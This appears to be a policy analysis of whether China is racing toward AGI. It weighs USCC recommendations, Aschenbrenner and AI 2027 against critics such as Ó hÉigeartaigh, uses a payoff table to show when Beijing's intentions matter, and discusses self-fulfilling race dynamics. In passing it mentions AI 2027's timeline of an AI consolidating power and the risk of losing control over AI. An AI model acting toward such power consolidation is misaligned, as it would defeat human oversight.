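The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, went further in November 2024. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Unlike Aschenbrenner's prediction, this is a claim about the present, so it needs evidence of what China was doing in 2024.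 Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", but this assumes that China is pursuing AGI, which the commission needed to show.

OpenAI has made similar claims for longer. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that the warning "was just being used as a sales pitch". ChinaTalk notes that OpenAI has more recently said China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". The State Council's 2017 plan set 2030 as the date for leading the world in AI, but it did not set that date for AGI.

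Dario Amodei of Anthropic relies less on claims about what Beijing wants. He has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that allied democracies develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Someone who saw only a modest chance that China would try to build it first could still support that policy because the outcome would be so bad.

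### How American accounts changed after 2024

The commission's staff now describe Chinese strategy very differently. In *Two Loops*, a USCC staff paper from March, Luong (2026) wrote that China has "a fundamentally different theory of how AI leadership is won", by getting AI into use everywhere and improving it as people use it. Luong leaves open whether Beijing prefers this approach or adopted it because it lacks chips. By August Kuiken, now vice chair, was calling a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to a Reuters story retold by the Chinese news site 观察者网. The topics listed for USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include data and the "AI tech stack" but not AGI.

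Other parts of Congress have also moved on to different fears. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes China's free models as a strategy to make other countries dependent on China, and says China has started to profit from it.

Washington's own aims changed in the same period. Transformer describes a Trump administration divided over whether AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy there, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". Americans with this goal now conclude that Beijing wants the world to run on Chinese models. They may have learned from the evidence, since China issued the AI+ programme and released most of its best free models after the commission made its 2024 recommendation. But anyone who thinks the earlier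 account was a projection has reason to check whether the new one is too.

Some of these writers have also changed their advice. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists it among calls for international limits on superintelligence or a worldwide pause. Such limits would need China's consent, so the AI Futures Project presumably thinks Beijing might give it. In September, Amodei proposed that the industry "pace the frontier". Both are new views about what America should do, and neither amounts to a retraction of the earlier views about Beijing.

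### Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the charge at length in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that the story of two countries racing to dominate the world through AI began as "a fiction" and in important ways remains one.

1. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.
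2. Almost everyone who promotes the strong version of the race story is in the West, and the story doesn't match the way people in China talk about AI.
3. The race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.
4. Many of the people who promote the story gain from it through investments, looser regulation or political influence.
5. They use it to justify progress at any cost, including policies that favour AI companies over the rest of society.

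Transformer adds that American policymakers have turned China into a "two-dimensional mirror" for their own fears and dreams. Graham Webster told the magazine that achieving AGI is "a heroic narrative" in the United States, in which one lab brings humanity into a new era, and that he doesn't see this in most Chinese discussion. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) argues that the two-country picture itself may misrepresent how AI capability is spread around the world.

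The second step is strong for China's government, because none of the three American ideas appears in Xi's published speeches or the State Council's plans. It is weaker for companies, since Liang Wenfeng and Tang Jie both talk about AGI much as Americans do. The third step is less convincing now that Moonshot and Z.ai have released models close to the American frontier.

The fourth step gives readers a reason to check what OpenAI or Palantir's advisers say about China, but a company can profit from a claim that is true. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essays, and Transformer reports that the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. He might have started the fund because he believed what he had written.

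The critics are also less independent of each other than they look. Much of the Transformer article is based on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the essay in The Wire China, and Rendall and colleagues quote him for their main claim about where the story came from. They may all be right, but their agreement adds little to his original evidence.

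The word "fiction" is also slightly too strong. Transformer itself traces American fears of losing an AI race to the State Council's 2017 plan, which was real, though Americans read too much into it.

### Replies to the charge

Most of the critics' evidence is about what Beijing thinks now, whereas Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* describe what it would think later. Both expected China's leaders to be fairly indifferent to AGI in 2025, so evidence that they were indifferent doesn't refute either account. The better test is how Beijing behaves as AGI comes to look nearer.

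That test already has some results. In *AI 2027*, China's leader changes course in mid-2026. The real Chinese government spent July 2026 dividing a limited number of imported chips among rival companies. Aschenbrenner listed signs that would make the Party take note, including the early automation of software engineering and an explosion in AI revenue. Both have since appeared, yet Beijing still kept out most of Nvidia's H200 chips. The signs may not have been strong enough, or only the date may have been wrong, but the predictions can't usefully guide policy if they allow for any length of delay.

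Leaders can also change course quickly. Aschenbrenner compares China with Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out but was competing hard a year and a half later. In December 2022, the Chinese government dropped most of its zero-Covid policy within weeks, after defending it for nearly three years. A change of mind about AGI could take effect just as quickly, because hundreds of thousands of H200s are already in Hong Kong.

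A USCC bulletin of 10 November 2026 reports that China has proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models, a few months after officials discussed the idea with companies. A government racing to build AGI would do this, but fear of hackers would also explain it, and the rules are still only a proposal. Even so, China's openness with its models is now weaker evidence against a race.

Another reply is that the critics make the opposite mistake and take official modesty at face value. In ChinaTalk's debate, the Skeptic quoted Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang as saying that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer answered that this was diplomatic rhetoric meant to avoid frightening Americans further. We can't tell from Ding's words which of them is right.

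The Skeptic had better evidence in the way China licenses chatbots. Baidu had a demonstration version of its ERNIE bot ready in March 2023, but it had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and license the bot for public use. China's government was willing to hold back one of its leading companies just after ChatGPT had shown what such products could do. Baidu lost time and users, so the delay is hard to dismiss as a pose. But it shows only that the government was in no hurry to release AI, and a government could be slow to license chatbots while pushing hard on research.

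### How Chinese readers received *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* reached Chinese readers within a day of its release, mostly without the parts about China. The technology outlet 新智元 published an article on 4 April 2025 that also ran on Sina Finance and The Paper, two large news sites. It included a timeline from automated programming to an AI consolidating its power, but nothing about China. On the video site Bilibili, one account posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast with two of the authors. The excerpt ended well before a section called "Race with China".

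Readers of the original were often hostile to it. On Tencent News, a blogger responded to the line in which China fully awakens in mid-2026 by joking that it had surely woken up ahead of schedule. A thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had 155,480 views within about two weeks. Many contributors objected that the scenario made China the villain. Some called it half science fiction, and some suspected that it was meant to influence American policy, a suspicion close to Ó hÉigeartaigh's charge.

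None of these writers was speaking for the government. Those who cut the parts about China were probably protecting themselves, since the scenario includes the possible fall of the Party. Censors left the *AI 2027* website open to readers in China, perhaps because so few people were visiting it. If Beijing began to treat AGI as a national security matter, it would have a reason to control such discussion more tightly, so a future clampdown could be a sign of that change. The lack of one in April 2025 is only slight evidence of what the leadership thought.

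### When Beijing's intentions matter for American policy

A simple example shows when the dispute over how Beijing sees AGI should affect what Washington does. Suppose the United States and China each decide once whether to race to AGI or hold back. The invented scores below show how good each outcome would be for the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4 | 0 |
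| **US races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that China races. On average, racing gives the United States 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Holding back gives it 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 4*p*. Racing is better when 3 − *p* is greater than 4 − 4*p*, or when *p* is greater than one third.

If the chance of a Chinese race is 20%, the United States does better by holding back (3.2 against 2.8). If the chance is 50%, it does better by racing (2.5 against 2). With these scores, critics have to show that the chance is below one in three, not just that Beijing probably isn't racing. That chance has to include the possibility that Beijing starts later, when it might be too late for Washington to respond.

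Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, because the winner gains lasting dominance. Racing then gives the United States 5 − 3*p*, which is more than 4 − 4*p* whatever *p* is, so Washington should race even if it is certain that China won't. If the same scores apply to China, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would prefer that neither did. Aschenbrenner seems to see the contest roughly this way, which would explain how he can admit that he doesn't know Beijing's intentions and still be sure that America must win.

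China's intentions also don't matter if racing is so dangerous that the United States should hold back whatever China does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also imply that racing is extremely dangerous, because it makes war, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely. Suppose a race between both countries scores −1 for the United States, worse than letting China race alone, while racing alone is still worth 3. If *p* is the probability that China races, racing gives the United States 3 − 4*p*, which is always less than the 4 − 4*p* it gets from holding back.

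Beijing's intentions therefore matter most to people between these positions, who would rather both countries held back but fear that only their own would. Much of the argument about China is about what AGI would do for its first owner. Two people could agree about every Chinese speech and budget and still recommend opposite policies, because one scores racing alone at 3 and the other at 5.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think a lead in AI would matter much less than Aschenbrenner expects, because ideas in the field spread so fast. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and DeepSeek had mastered the approach four months later. They accept that recursive self-improvement might produce a lasting lead. But they expect its returns to diminish as hardware and electricity become limiting, and China builds power stations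 much faster than the United States. Their case is reasonable but not conclusive, because a four-month lead could matter far more than it did in 2024 if AI speeds up research enough.

The example also leaves out that governments can race faster or slower, inspect each other's data centres if they agree to, and change their minds. Most importantly, *p* isn't fixed, because China's decision depends partly on what it sees the United States do.

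### How a mistaken belief can make itself true

Suppose China has the same scores as the United States in the table, and neither country wants to race. Americans wrongly put the chance of a Chinese race at one half, so they race. Chinese leaders see this and raise their own estimate of the chance of an American race well above one third, so they race too. Americans then see China's new programme and conclude that they were right all along. Both countries score 2 instead of 4.

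Arbel and Tokson call a belief like this a "hyperstition", meaning that it comes true because people act on it. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is visibly racing, but they warn that China may feel forced to race if the idea of a race takes hold.

The original Manhattan Project went wrong in a slightly different way. It shows that a country racing against an imaginary rival can provoke a different country into racing. Scientists in Britain and America feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but the German programme was small and never came close. Their mistake didn't make Germany race, but it did lead to an American bomb. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned a modest Soviet programme into a crash effort that produced a bomb in 1949.

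In AI, China has reacted most clearly to American export controls. These made self-reliance in chips more urgent, although Beijing had set up its semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the main controls. Beijing then turned away most of the H200s it could have had, so the controls seem to have made China's leaders more determined to manage without American suppliers. There is no visible sign that the controls made them more determined to win a race to AGI.

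There is less evidence about the effect of American statements. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai at the time, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand, and it describes advocates' difficulties rather than a government decision. A month later the State Council issued the AI+ Opinions, which set targets for adoption but none for AGI. This is some evidence against the idea that American statements were pushing Beijing into a race.

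American influence isn't needed to explain the sentence on exploring paths to 通用人工智能 (AGI) in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The plan followed two years of loud American talk about racing, which makes influence more plausible, but Chinese officials were already using similar words before Aschenbrenner's essays and the commission's Manhattan Project proposal.

China's proposed limits on exporting frontier models may be the closest thing so far to a self-fulfilling race. The USCC's bulletin presents them as a new tool in technological competition with the United States. But Chinese officials began discussing such limits soon after Anthropic's Mythos appeared, and they were probably reacting to that model at least as much as to what Americans had said about China.

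Race thinking can do harm even if China never joins the race. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke point out that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. The US government also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. These decisions made it harder for the two countries to work together on dangers that worry both, though their governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026.

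Chinese leaders can make the mirror-imaging mistake as well. Paul Triolo thinks they suspect Washington of racing. If so, they could find support in Aschenbrenner's essays, or in Trump's statement, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Trump also agreed to sell China the H200 chip, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the American government hasn't consistently been racing either.
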